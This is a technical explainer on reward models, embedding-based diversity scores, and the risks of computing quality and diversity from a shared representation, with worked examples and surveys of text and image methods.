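# Measuring output diversity in the reward model's own representation

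## Reward models, embeddings and diversity scores

A reward model is a neural network that rates the quality of an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated image, with a single number. Developers train it on comparisons in which someone picked the better of two outputs, then use its scores to train a generator or to choose among a generator's samples. A generator optimized only for this score tends to produce similar outputs, so some training and search methods add a diversity bonus, which is extra reward for an output that differs from the others sampled for the same prompt.

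A diversity bonus requires a measure of how much outputs differ. The usual approach turns each output into a vector of learned features and measures the distances between vectors. A reward model already computes such a vector when it scores an output, so reusing it takes almost no extra computation. Whether the vector works for measuring diversity as well as for scoring depends on which features the model learned to encode.

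### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model has two parts. A feature extractor $\phi$, usually a pretrained language model, reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a vector $\phi(x,y)$. A small scoring head $g$ turns that vector into the score:

$$r(x,y) = g(\phi(x,y))$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training from preference data, describes the default design. The vector is the language model's internal state at the last token of the response. The head is a single linear layer, so the score is a weighted sum of the features.

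Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that the annotator chose ($y_c$) and one that the annotator rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, ties the scores to the probability of that choice:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

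$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training usually adjusts $\phi$ along with $g$, so the features also shift towards whatever predicts the annotators' choices.

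The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. The reward therefore has no natural zero. This makes it awkward to multiply the reward by another quantity, because the product depends on that arbitrary constant.

### Embeddings and the similarity matrix

The vector $\phi(x,y)$ is an embedding, and a network that produces embeddings is an encoder. A reward model's feature extractor is one encoder. Others include sentence encoders, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby embeddings.

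The common way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus that value. After scaling every embedding to length 1, the cosine is simply the dot product, and for $n$ responses to one prompt the pairwise values fill an $n \times n$ table, the similarity matrix or Gram matrix:

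$$K_{ij} = \phi(x,y_i)^\top \phi(x,y_j)$$

The diagonal entries of $K$ are all 1, since each response matches itself perfectly. The three diversity scores below depend only on $K$, so anything the encoder left out of the vectors cannot affect them.

### Three diversity scores

**Mean pairwise distance** averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - K_{ij})$$

The measure also has a version for individual responses, which averages one response's distance to each of the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for training, but replaces the cosine with a yes-or-no classifier that judges whether two responses mean the same thing. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a short joke about programming, and two of the four responses use the same pun on "bug". Each of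 those two differs from two of the other three responses and scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes get the full score of 1.

**Log-determinant diversity** is the logarithm of the determinant of $K$. The determinant equals the squared volume of the parallelepiped that the embedding vectors span. For two responses with cosine $c$ it is $1 - c^2$, the squared area of a parallelogram with sides of length 1. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, prefer this measure over mean pairwise distance, which a generator can raise by producing a few tight clusters far apart. However, two near-duplicates send the determinant towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity, which destabilises training. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix to $K$ before taking the determinant. Two identical responses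 then score $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and two orthogonal ones $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. This keeps the score finite, but the two cases now differ by only about 0.29.

**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of species diversity in ecology, uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. These add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares of $n$ species in a population:

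$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result can be interpreted as the effective number of distinct responses. It is 1 if all $n$ responses are identical and $n$ if they are all mutually orthogonal.

For two unit vectors the scores come out as follows.

| Two responses | Cosine | Mean distance | Determinant | Log-determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 1 |
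| At 60 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 1.75 |
| Orthogonal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With three responses, the measures can give conflicting results. If two responses are identical and the third is orthogonal to both, the mean distance is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 1.89, but the determinant is 0, the same as for three identical responses. A single duplicate makes the determinant 0, however varied the rest of the set is.

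None of the three scores measures diversity perfectly, even with perfect embeddings. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) sets out three requirements: the score should rise whenever any pairwise distance rises, a set should always score lower with a duplicate than with a non-duplicate in its place, and the score should change smoothly. No measure the paper reviews meets all three, and the two it constructs that do take too much computation to be practical. In one of its examples, with three items, raising a single similarity from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312, although the items have become more alike. In another, moving one of three points on a circle further from both of the others lowers the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the outer two points were already more than a right angle apart, and vectors that approach opposite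 directions lie closer to a single line. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) reports failures of the same kind under a different similarity function, and proposes a new measure that passes the tests the Vendi score and the determinant fail. These small, constructed examples show that the scores can rank sets in the wrong order, but not how often that happens with real responses.

### Why reward diversity at all

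The plain objective of reinforcement learning gives a generator no reason to vary. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out, putting all probability on one top-scoring response is an optimal solution, even when several other responses have the same score. The standard brake is a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy (the generator's distribution over responses) becomes

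$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This reduces the collapse but does not eliminate it. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about seven. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through such training, for random character descriptions, and more than 10% of them used the first name "Astrid". Li and colleagues found that training on quality alone cut the number of distinct answers per prompt by more than half in a model with 8 billion parameters and by about a fifth in one with 70 billion.

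How much variety a model loses, and at which stage, is less settled. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through successive training stages on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The average Vendi score, computed with a general sentence encoder, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 at the end, while variety of wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, one line of models used more varied wording but produced more similar stories. Its score on a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean distance between sentence embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

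The models trained to reason step by step lost most of their diversity before preference training. Their embedding diversity fell to 62% below the base model's during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and dropped only 4 percentage points more during preference training. Their examples came from just two teacher models. A related line of models, trained on more varied examples, fell to 38% below the base during supervised fine-tuning and dropped another 23 points during preference training.

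Some of the lost variety was also in wrong answers, and so not worth having. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from removing incorrect outputs and how much was narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct outputs made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, but under 10% on the programming test HumanEval.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build that distinction into the measure itself. Their effective semantic diversity is the share of sampled outputs that are both valid and different in meaning from the other valid ones:

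$$\frac{\text{number of distinct meanings among valid outputs}}{\text{number of outputs sampled}}$$

The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. Each task specifies a function's inputs but not its purpose. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all the test inputs. No such test exists for stories, so a language model graded the quality and similarity of the responses to 100 story prompts.

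The conclusion about preference training then depends on what one counts. The table compares preference-tuned models with supervised fine-tuned models from the same families. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and positive values mean the preference-tuned models were more diverse.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (distinct four-token sequences) | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Program structure | −1.30 | not applicable |
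| Distance between outputs, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

The distance in the third row comes from an encoder for programs and from the language-model judge for stories. Preference training seems to reduce diversity in both domains by that measure, but to increase it by effective semantic diversity. Diversity of wording falls in code and rises in fiction. In the workshop version of the paper, Shypula and colleagues describe the contrast in code as one between "diversity in form and diversity in content".

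The preference-tuned models gained overall because many more of their programs worked. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, these models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones. Someone who draws 32 samples and throws away the broken ones is still better off with the preference-tuned model, but the lower diversity among its valid programs is the part that a diversity bonus might repair. The evidence from programs is firmer than the evidence from stories, because running the code determined both validity and meaning, while a single language model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied both grades for the stories.

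### Joining the bonus to the quality reward

The simplest combination is a sum. Chen and colleagues train on the total reward of $k$ responses plus a weighted log-determinant:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det K$$

Researchers have to choose the weight $\alpha$, which sets how much quality the generator may give up for diversity. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a recent method for tasks without checkable answers, standardises its diversity bonus and adds it with a weight of 0.1.

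Li and colleagues instead multiply each response's quality score by its diversity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so they don't have to choose a weight or reconcile two rewards on different scales. When they tested both forms on the same 8-billion-parameter model, the results were close. With the product, the model won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and gave 5.49 distinct answers per prompt. With the sum, it won 53.2% and gave 5.23. The sum did slightly better on creative writing prompts.

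*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) also uses a product for evaluation, multiplying a set's Vendi score by its mean quality. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) uses an older form that scales each item's unit vector by its quality, so the volume of the set grows with better items and with wider angles between them. Chen and colleagues show that their sum leads to the same geometry. Their best policy picks sets of responses with probability proportional to a squared volume, where a response's reward determines the length of its vector and its meaning determines the direction.

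One problem with multiplying reward by diversity is that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the preference model unchanged, but it turns $r \times D$, where $D$ is the diversity term, into $r \times D + c \times D$, which adds a diversity bonus of weight $c$. If rewards are negative, greater diversity lowers the product. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes for this reason that the quality-weighted Vendi score means little unless mean quality is at least zero.

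The other hazard is that a product can rank a worse generator above a better one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* with three possible answers. A and B are right (reward 1), C is wrong (reward 0), and any two different answers are at distance 1. A generator that splits its answers evenly between A and C is right half the time and has an average product of 0.25. One that gives A 99% of the time and C otherwise is nearly always right, but its average product is only about 0.01 because its answers rarely differ. The ideal generator, which splits evenly between A and B, still scores highest at 0.5, but before reaching it, training may favour wrong answers because they add variety. A sum avoids this particular reversal if the weight on diversity is below about 1.

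Lanchantin and colleagues use a reward threshold to treat quality and diversity separately. They sample a pool of responses, score them with a reward model, and group those within a chosen percentage of the top of the pool's reward range. The most diverse response in that group becomes the preferred example for training, and the least diverse response in a matching group at the bottom becomes the rejected example. If the percentage is zero, this is ordinary preference training on the best and worst responses. A response below the top group's cut-off cannot become the preferred example, however diverse it is, and differences in quality within that group don't affect the choice.

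All of these recipes treat quality and diversity as separate measurements, but they are not independent when both are computed from the same $\phi$. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a small example in which annotators prefer one response to another two times out of three, but the extractor keeps only a feature that the two responses share. Both responses then have the same vector, so any head $g$ must give them the same score despite the annotators' preference. The distance between them under $\phi$ is also zero, so a diversity bonus would treat them as copies. The opposite error can also affect both measurements. If $\phi$ responds strongly to something trivial, such as layout, that feature can change the quality score and also make two equivalent responses look far apart. A sum, product or threshold then combines two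 numbers that share the same error, and neither can be used to detect it in the other.

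## Systems in which quality and diversity share a representation

How serious a shared error is depends on how much the quality and diversity measurements have in common. Some systems compute both from the same vector, while others use two separate networks trained on overlapping data. The table lists these arrangements from most to least shared.

| Degree of sharing | What the two measurements have in common | Where it occurs |
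|---|---|---|
| Same layer | One feature vector: a weighted sum of it gives quality, and distances between vectors give diversity | Choosing which comparisons a reward model should learn from |
| Same backbone, different heads | One network, to which each measurement adds its own final step | Image generation, with CLIP features behind both measurements |
| Same judge, two questions | One language model, prompted once about quality and once about kind | Searches for varied stories and poems |
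| Different models, common origins | Starting weights, pretraining data or annotators, but not the final weights | Recent methods for text, and many checks on image generators |

The strictest degree of sharing is rare. The clear published cases use it to choose which responses annotators compare, not to reward a generator for variety. Recent methods for training text generators mostly measure quality with one model and diversity with another. The middle degrees are common, especially in image generation.

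### Choosing comparisons with the reward model's own features

Human labels are expensive, so active learning methods pick the examples from which a model would learn most. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, do this for reward models. They take the vector just before the final linear layer and compute, for each candidate pair of responses, the difference $d_i$ between the two vectors. They then look for the batch $C$ of pairs that maximises

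$$\det\Big(\sum_{i \in C} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the reward model's current estimate of the probability that the annotator will prefer the first response. The sum is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how tightly the labels would pin down the final layer's weights. Statisticians call this choice D-optimal design. Like log-determinant diversity, it favours vectors that span a large volume. Here, though, the vectors are differences between paired responses, and a difference counts for more when the outcome is uncertain.

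Suppose a reward model has two features, with weights 0 and 3, and the batch already contains a pair that differs by one unit in the first. Adding a second pair with the same difference leaves the determinant at 0. Adding a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature instead raises it to about 0.011, but a two-unit difference raises it only to about 0.002, because the model already predicts that pair's outcome with more than 99% confidence. The quality score therefore uses the same features as the diversity measure and also affects how much each difference counts.

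Shen and colleagues tested the method on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. In each round, each method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label from 22,500 candidates, which came from 500 prompts. They then retrained their own reward model, a small network on top of fixed language-model embeddings. D-optimal design gave better and more stable results than the alternatives, which included maximising variety alone and choosing only the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes.

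Sharing features is partly an advantage here, because the aim is to estimate the final layer's weights, and a difference that the features omit cannot help with that. But if two responses have the same feature vector, $d_i$ is zero and the pair adds nothing to the determinant. The selection criterion then gives no reason to send the pair to an annotator, whose answer might have revealed what the features omit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the last-layer features are informative. Retraining between rounds can change those features, but not the embeddings they are computed from. The experiments also do not show how often the method misses differences that matter to people, because a reward model supplied both the labels and the final grades.

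*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) goes further by freezing the whole backbone and training only a linear head. Its baselines include D-optimal design in the frozen features. Freezing the backbone makes it possible to prove how many labels a method needs, but it also means that more labels can't add a missing feature.

This arrangement predates reward models for chatbots. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), a robot learns its operator's preferences from choices between pairs of trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as a car's speed, its heading and its distance to other cars. To keep its questions diverse, the method measures the distances between them in those same features. An engineer can read such a list of features and notice that one is missing, which is much harder with the last layer of a neural network.

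### CLIP scores and CLIP distances

CLIP is a family of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. It places images and texts in a common embedding space, and many of the quality scores in image generation build on it:

- The CLIP score is the cosine between an image's embedding and its prompt's embedding.
- The aesthetic score comes from a small network that takes the CLIP image embedding as input and learned from human ratings.
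- PickScore and HPS v2 are preference models with a CLIP architecture, as *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) describes them.

Several scores can therefore look more independent than they are. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) uses four scores, three of which (PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score) build on CLIP. The fourth, ImageReward, builds on a different network, BLIP.

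A common diversity measure for images is the mean pairwise distance between their CLIP embeddings. With $t(x)$ for the prompt's embedding and $\phi(y)$ for the image's, both scaled to length 1, the CLIP score is

$$r(x,y) = t(x)^\top \phi(y)$$

The CLIP score is a weighted sum of image features, with the prompt's embedding as the weights. The same features determine the distances between images, so this has the form of same-layer sharing if both measurements use the same CLIP model. Unlike a reward model, which learns from preference comparisons, CLIP learned its features from captions.

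*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) trains image generators with the CLIP score as the reward and measures diversity as the mean distance between CLIP embeddings. The paper adds a BLIP-based evaluation of quality "to mitigate architecture-specific biases". It has no equivalent check for diversity, although the same biases could affect the diversity measurement.

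The aesthetic score is a case of one backbone with different heads. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares its method, LOOP, with the standard algorithm PPO on four animal prompts. Generators trained for the aesthetic score with PPO had the lowest diversity on every prompt. LOOP with four samples per prompt reached the highest reward and kept diversity high. But both the reward and the diversity measure use CLIP features. If training moved the images along a direction to which those features are highly sensitive, reward and measured diversity could rise together without a matching rise in variety that people would notice.

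CLIP can detect a large collapse in diversity, however. *StyleDomain* (2022) compares four ways of adapting an image generator to a new style, using CLIP to score both quality and diversity. One method matched the others on quality but had much lower diversity, and its collapse to almost a single picture was visible in the images. The evaluation used a larger CLIP encoder than the two used in training, which protects against quirks of particular weights but not against weaknesses common to all CLIP encoders. Shared features are more of a concern for smaller changes in diversity, which are harder to confirm by eye.

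### CLIP in quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search uses diversity to guide the search itself, whereas the cases above only measured it in the results. MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity algorithm, sorts candidates into the cells of a grid by kind and keeps only the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. An error about kind puts a candidate in the wrong cell, and an error about quality can make the algorithm discard the better of two candidates.

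*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) searched for faces that an image generator could produce. CLIP compared each image with three text prompts. One, such as "A photo of Beyonce", set the quality score, and the other two, "A small child" and "A woman with long blonde hair", set the axes of the grid of saved images. In some of the Beyoncé runs, the search moved far outside the generator's normal range of inputs. The resulting images were poor, but CLIP gave them high scores, so they overwrote better ones in the grid.

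The search also failed to find young versions of Jennifer Lopez's face when the grid used "A small child" as a stand-in for age. A run with "A frowning person" instead showed that the generator could produce such faces and that CLIP could recognise them. The paper attributes the failure to using a text prompt as a proxy for age, and suggests a model that predicts age directly. It also warns that CLIP may perform differently for celebrities of different ethnic backgrounds. Errors occurred in both the quality and diversity measures, which use the same encoder, but they do not isolate the effect of sharing it, since a separate quality model could also overrate strange images.

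Later work kept the design. In an experiment in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, CLIP compares each image with a prompt such as "A photo of a detective from a noir film" to measure quality, and with seven pairs of opposing descriptions to measure diversity. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) ties the two more closely. It generates faces of hikers, assigns each to the landscape photograph with the highest CLIP similarity, and includes that similarity in the face's quality score. If CLIP overrates a match, the face can land in the wrong cell with an inflated score. The objective penalizes leaving the generator's training distribution, which guards against the kind of failure in the Beyoncé runs but not against a wrong match between two normal images.

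*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2024) uses CLIP for both quality and diversity, but adds a separate head for diversity. The quality score is the CLIP score. The diversity head is a linear projection from 512 CLIP features to two, trained on 10,000 similarity judgments from DreamSim, a model that was itself trained on human judgments. The projection can change how much each CLIP feature counts, but it cannot recover information that CLIP left out.

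In a blind comparison, 67% of responses still called the new sets more diverse, while 25% chose the top-scoring images from ordinary sampling. The mean distance between images also rose from 0.405 to 0.517, but this was again measured with DreamSim, so the human result is better evidence. It shows that a search can produce visible variety even when the quality and diversity measures both use CLIP.

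### One language model as judge of both

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, extended this kind of search to creative writing. At each step, a language model writes a new text using one from the grid as an example. A second language model then answers whether the new text is a good one on the requested topic, yes or no, and what kind of text it is, for example whether an opinion is positive or negative. The probabilities of the possible answers to the first question give the quality score, and those for the second give the text's position on an axis of 20 cells.

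The same weights process the same text both times, but the questions differ, so the answers can draw on different features. The sharing is therefore looser than in a single fixed vector and harder to inspect.

The researchers ran the search on opinions about eating vegetables and on short stories about a spy and a politician. They measured success by adding up the best quality score in each cell. By the judge's grades, the search clearly beat every baseline. Its advantage was much smaller on a human version of the same measure, where it scored 0.772, against 0.767 for repeated sampling from one fixed prompt. Readers gave the fixed-prompt texts a higher average quality rating, 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. Each set contained only five texts, so the human comparison is rough, but it gives little support for a gap as large as the one in the judge's grades.

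Bradley and colleagues also checked the two kinds of judgment separately. The judge agreed with a human reader about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. Where both readers gave the same label, the judge matched it 82% of the time. Its quality scores mostly rose with human ratings, but the relation disappeared among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspected reward hacking and proposed using several AI models, hoping these would have "uncorrelated blind spots". But separate checks can't show whether the texts with inflated quality scores were also the ones put in the wrong categories, which is the particular risk when one model makes both judgments.

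Their appendix includes a variant in which an embedding model judged both quality and category. Quality was the similarity between a text and the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Category depended on whether the text was closer to a description of a positive opinion or of a negative one. The top-scoring texts were near copies of the quality phrase. Across four matched set-ups, human readers rated the results 1.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the prompted language model was the judge.

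This comparison doesn't test whether sharing an embedding is harmful, because both versions used a single model for quality and category. They differed in how that model produced its answers. A quality score that rewards resemblance to a short phrase would encourage copying the phrase even if another encoder measured diversity. The result is also based on only five texts per set-up. It does show that plain embedding similarity can be a very poor quality score when a search optimises it.

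In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and assigned each to one of five genres and one of five tones. After 200 steps the search had a total score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. Both totals are based on GPT-4's own ratings. The story results of Shypula and colleagues have a similar weakness, because a single model did all the grading.

### Different models with common origins

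In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a frozen copy of the language model Qwen3-4B judges pairs of stories, and another copy is trained to write them. The optional diversity bonus comes from the last layer of the copy in training, so the judge and the source of the bonus start with the same weights and diverge during training.

With the bonus, the win rate against the original model fell from 69.3% to 48.9% on one writing benchmark and from 73.9% to 60.0% on another, while the score on a third rose from 80.9 to 82.2. The paper did not test a bonus from an unrelated encoder, so the losses may have had nothing to do with the shared origin of the bonus and the judge. It treats the bonus as an add-on and does not examine its relation to the judge.

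Other recent text methods separate the quality and diversity models more fully. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a reward model scores six responses to each prompt, and a semantic embedding measures each response's distance to its closest alternative. A response receives a diversity reward only if its quality score clears a threshold for that prompt. The paper warns that a generator could exploit a diversity-only reward by producing irrelevant, malformed or "superficially different" responses, and adds explicit penalties to discourage this. Chen and colleagues also compute their log-determinant bonus using a separate encoder. Li and colleagues measure diversity with a classifier, but they tested their results with a classifier related to the one used in training.

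In image generation, the representations used for quality and diversity are often only partly separate. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) trains on the aesthetic score and HPS v2, and measures diversity with DreamSim and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. To check whether images still match their prompts, it uses HPS v2 again, PickScore, and ImageReward. Of these three, only ImageReward doesn't use a CLIP backbone.

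In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) train a correction to the random noise from which an image generator starts, using one reward at a time. They measure diversity with LPIPS and with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. After 800 steps of training on PickScore, diversity across eight images per prompt was 101.2% of its original level by LPIPS and 99.5% by DINOv2. Neither measure comes from the reward model, so these results are better evidence of preserved diversity than a CLIP distance would be.

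Kim and colleagues' evidence on quality is more mixed. Training on any one reward also raised the other two, so they conclude that the method does not exploit the quirks of a single reward model. Training on the aesthetic score raised PickScore by 0.11, but both scores build on CLIP and could share a quirk. The gains in ImageReward are stronger support. It rose from 0.97 to 1.03 in the same run and to 1.13 after training on PickScore.

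## Differences the reward model cannot see

Two answers that $\phi$ maps to the same vector get the same reward and count as duplicates in any diversity score built on $\phi$. Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and two equally well-written answers are a ghost story and a comedy. If $\phi$ responds to the quality of the writing but not to genre, a generator that writes both scores no higher than one that writes the ghost story twice. This is a missed difference, where the encoder places together two outputs that people call different. No change to the scoring head, the bonus weight or the diversity formula can recover it.

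Exact equality is rare in a network with thousands of features, but near-equality has almost the same effect. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance. If the straight-line distance between two answers shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the cosine distance falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

The penalty for drifting from the original model may still preserve some variety of genre, but the diversity bonus doesn't help. It rewards whatever other differences $\phi$ captures, so the range of genres can narrow while measured diversity rises.

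### Finer features and conflicting preferences

Dong, Yu and Poupart show that keeping more features can make a reward model's quality score harder to learn. In their analysis, $\phi$ determines which responses the reward model can distinguish, and therefore which of the annotators' comparisons its scores have to fit. With more features, the model can distinguish more responses, so its scores have to fit more comparisons, and the added ones may contradict one another.

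One example has three responses and two yes-or-no features. Response A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. Annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two to one. Such a cycle can appear when researchers pool the preferences of people with different tastes, even if each person's preferences are consistent.

If $\phi$ keeps only the first feature, A and C share a vector, as described earlier. If $\phi$ keeps both features, each response has its own vector, but no set of scores fits all three preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one preference requires a score difference of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The three differences around the cycle would have to sum to about 2.08, but they always sum to zero because the cycle ends at the response where it began.

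Dong, Yu and Poupart turn this into an exact formula. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability that annotators prefer one response to another. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs to which $\phi$ gives the same two vectors. The gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

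where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two probabilities match and grows as they separate. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that annotators treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain distinguishable but that no single score can fit.

The table works out both terms for the three-response example, using the best possible scoring head and averaging over comparisons between different responses.

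| Features kept | Distinct vectors | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First only | 2 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

All three representations reach the same total loss, so the preference data can't be used to choose between them. But the choice affects a diversity score, because the same three responses count as one, two or three distinct items depending on the representation.

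Dong, Yu and Poupart prove a lower bound on the total loss with two terms, one that falls and one that rises as the representation gets finer. They measured both terms on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot dialogues, using pretrained sentence encoders for the real data. As the number of embedding dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement term rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A representation chosen for the quality score may therefore be coarser than one chosen for measuring diversity.

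Training the features and the head together does not reliably find the best balance either. Dong, Yu and Poupart analyse a process in which each round refits the reward model and shifts the responses towards higher rewards. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and the process can settle only where every response gets the same reward. However, their experiments varied the size of ready-made embeddings and did not follow a language reward model through training, so they do not show how coarse the features of such models become.

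### Equally good answers

The embedding is especially likely to lose differences between equally good answers. Suppose two responses tie with each other and are equally likely to beat any third response. Giving them the same vector leaves $\tilde p_\phi$ equal to $\bar p$ for every pair, so the embedding loss does not rise. The ghost story and the comedy could share a vector without making the reward model worse at predicting preferences.

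A tie can also result from strong but opposing preferences. If half of the annotators love ghost stories and the other half love comedies, the pooled comparisons split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about genre. A varied set of answers would be most valuable to these readers, but the training data show no overall preference between the two genres.

The gradient of the training loss shows what happens to such differences inside the network. With a linear head, $r = w^\top\phi$, and $P$ for the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, the gradients with respect to the two vectors are

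$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi(x,y_c)} = -(1-P)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi(x,y_r)} = (1-P)\,w$$

Each comparison directly pushes the chosen response's vector only along $w$ and the rejected response's vector only the opposite way. A difference at right angles to $w$ does not affect the preference loss, so training can change it only as a side effect of updating the network weights that all responses share.

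Regularisation can remove differences between feature vectors that don't affect the score. Weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting, penalises large weights. A simplified version of the problem treats the feature vectors as free variables and penalises their squared length directly. With $w=(2,0)$, the vectors $(1,3)$ and $(1,0)$ both score 2, but their squared lengths are 10 and 1. Removing the part of a vector at right angles to $w$ lowers the penalty without changing the score, so at the optimum every vector is a multiple of $w$.

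*Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) derives this kind of collapse for networks that use a single score to sort items into ordered categories. The argument above applies to any loss that depends on each vector only through $w^\top\phi$, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Some reward models, such as InfoRM with its information bottleneck, are designed to discard information unrelated to preference.

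A reward model has to use genre when the prompt asks for a comedy, because genre then affects quality. But the network can compare the genre with the request in its earlier layers, so the last layer can encode how well they match without encoding the genre itself.

### Neural regression collapse

Networks trained to predict numbers do lose features in this way. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, named the pattern neural regression collapse. Their definition covers networks that predict $n$ target numbers from a much longer feature vector. With $\tilde h_i$ for the feature vector of training example $i$, scaled to length 1, and $M$ for the number of examples, the first condition is

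$$\text{NRC1}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\|\tilde h_i-\text{proj}(\tilde h_i \mid \text{top } n \text{ principal components})\big\|^2 \to 0$$

The principal components are the directions along which the features vary most. NRC1 therefore measures how much of each feature vector lies outside the top $n$ components. The second condition, NRC2, measures how much lies outside the span of the final layer's weights. With a single target, the two conditions together mean that all the feature vectors lie on the line spanned by the scoring weights.

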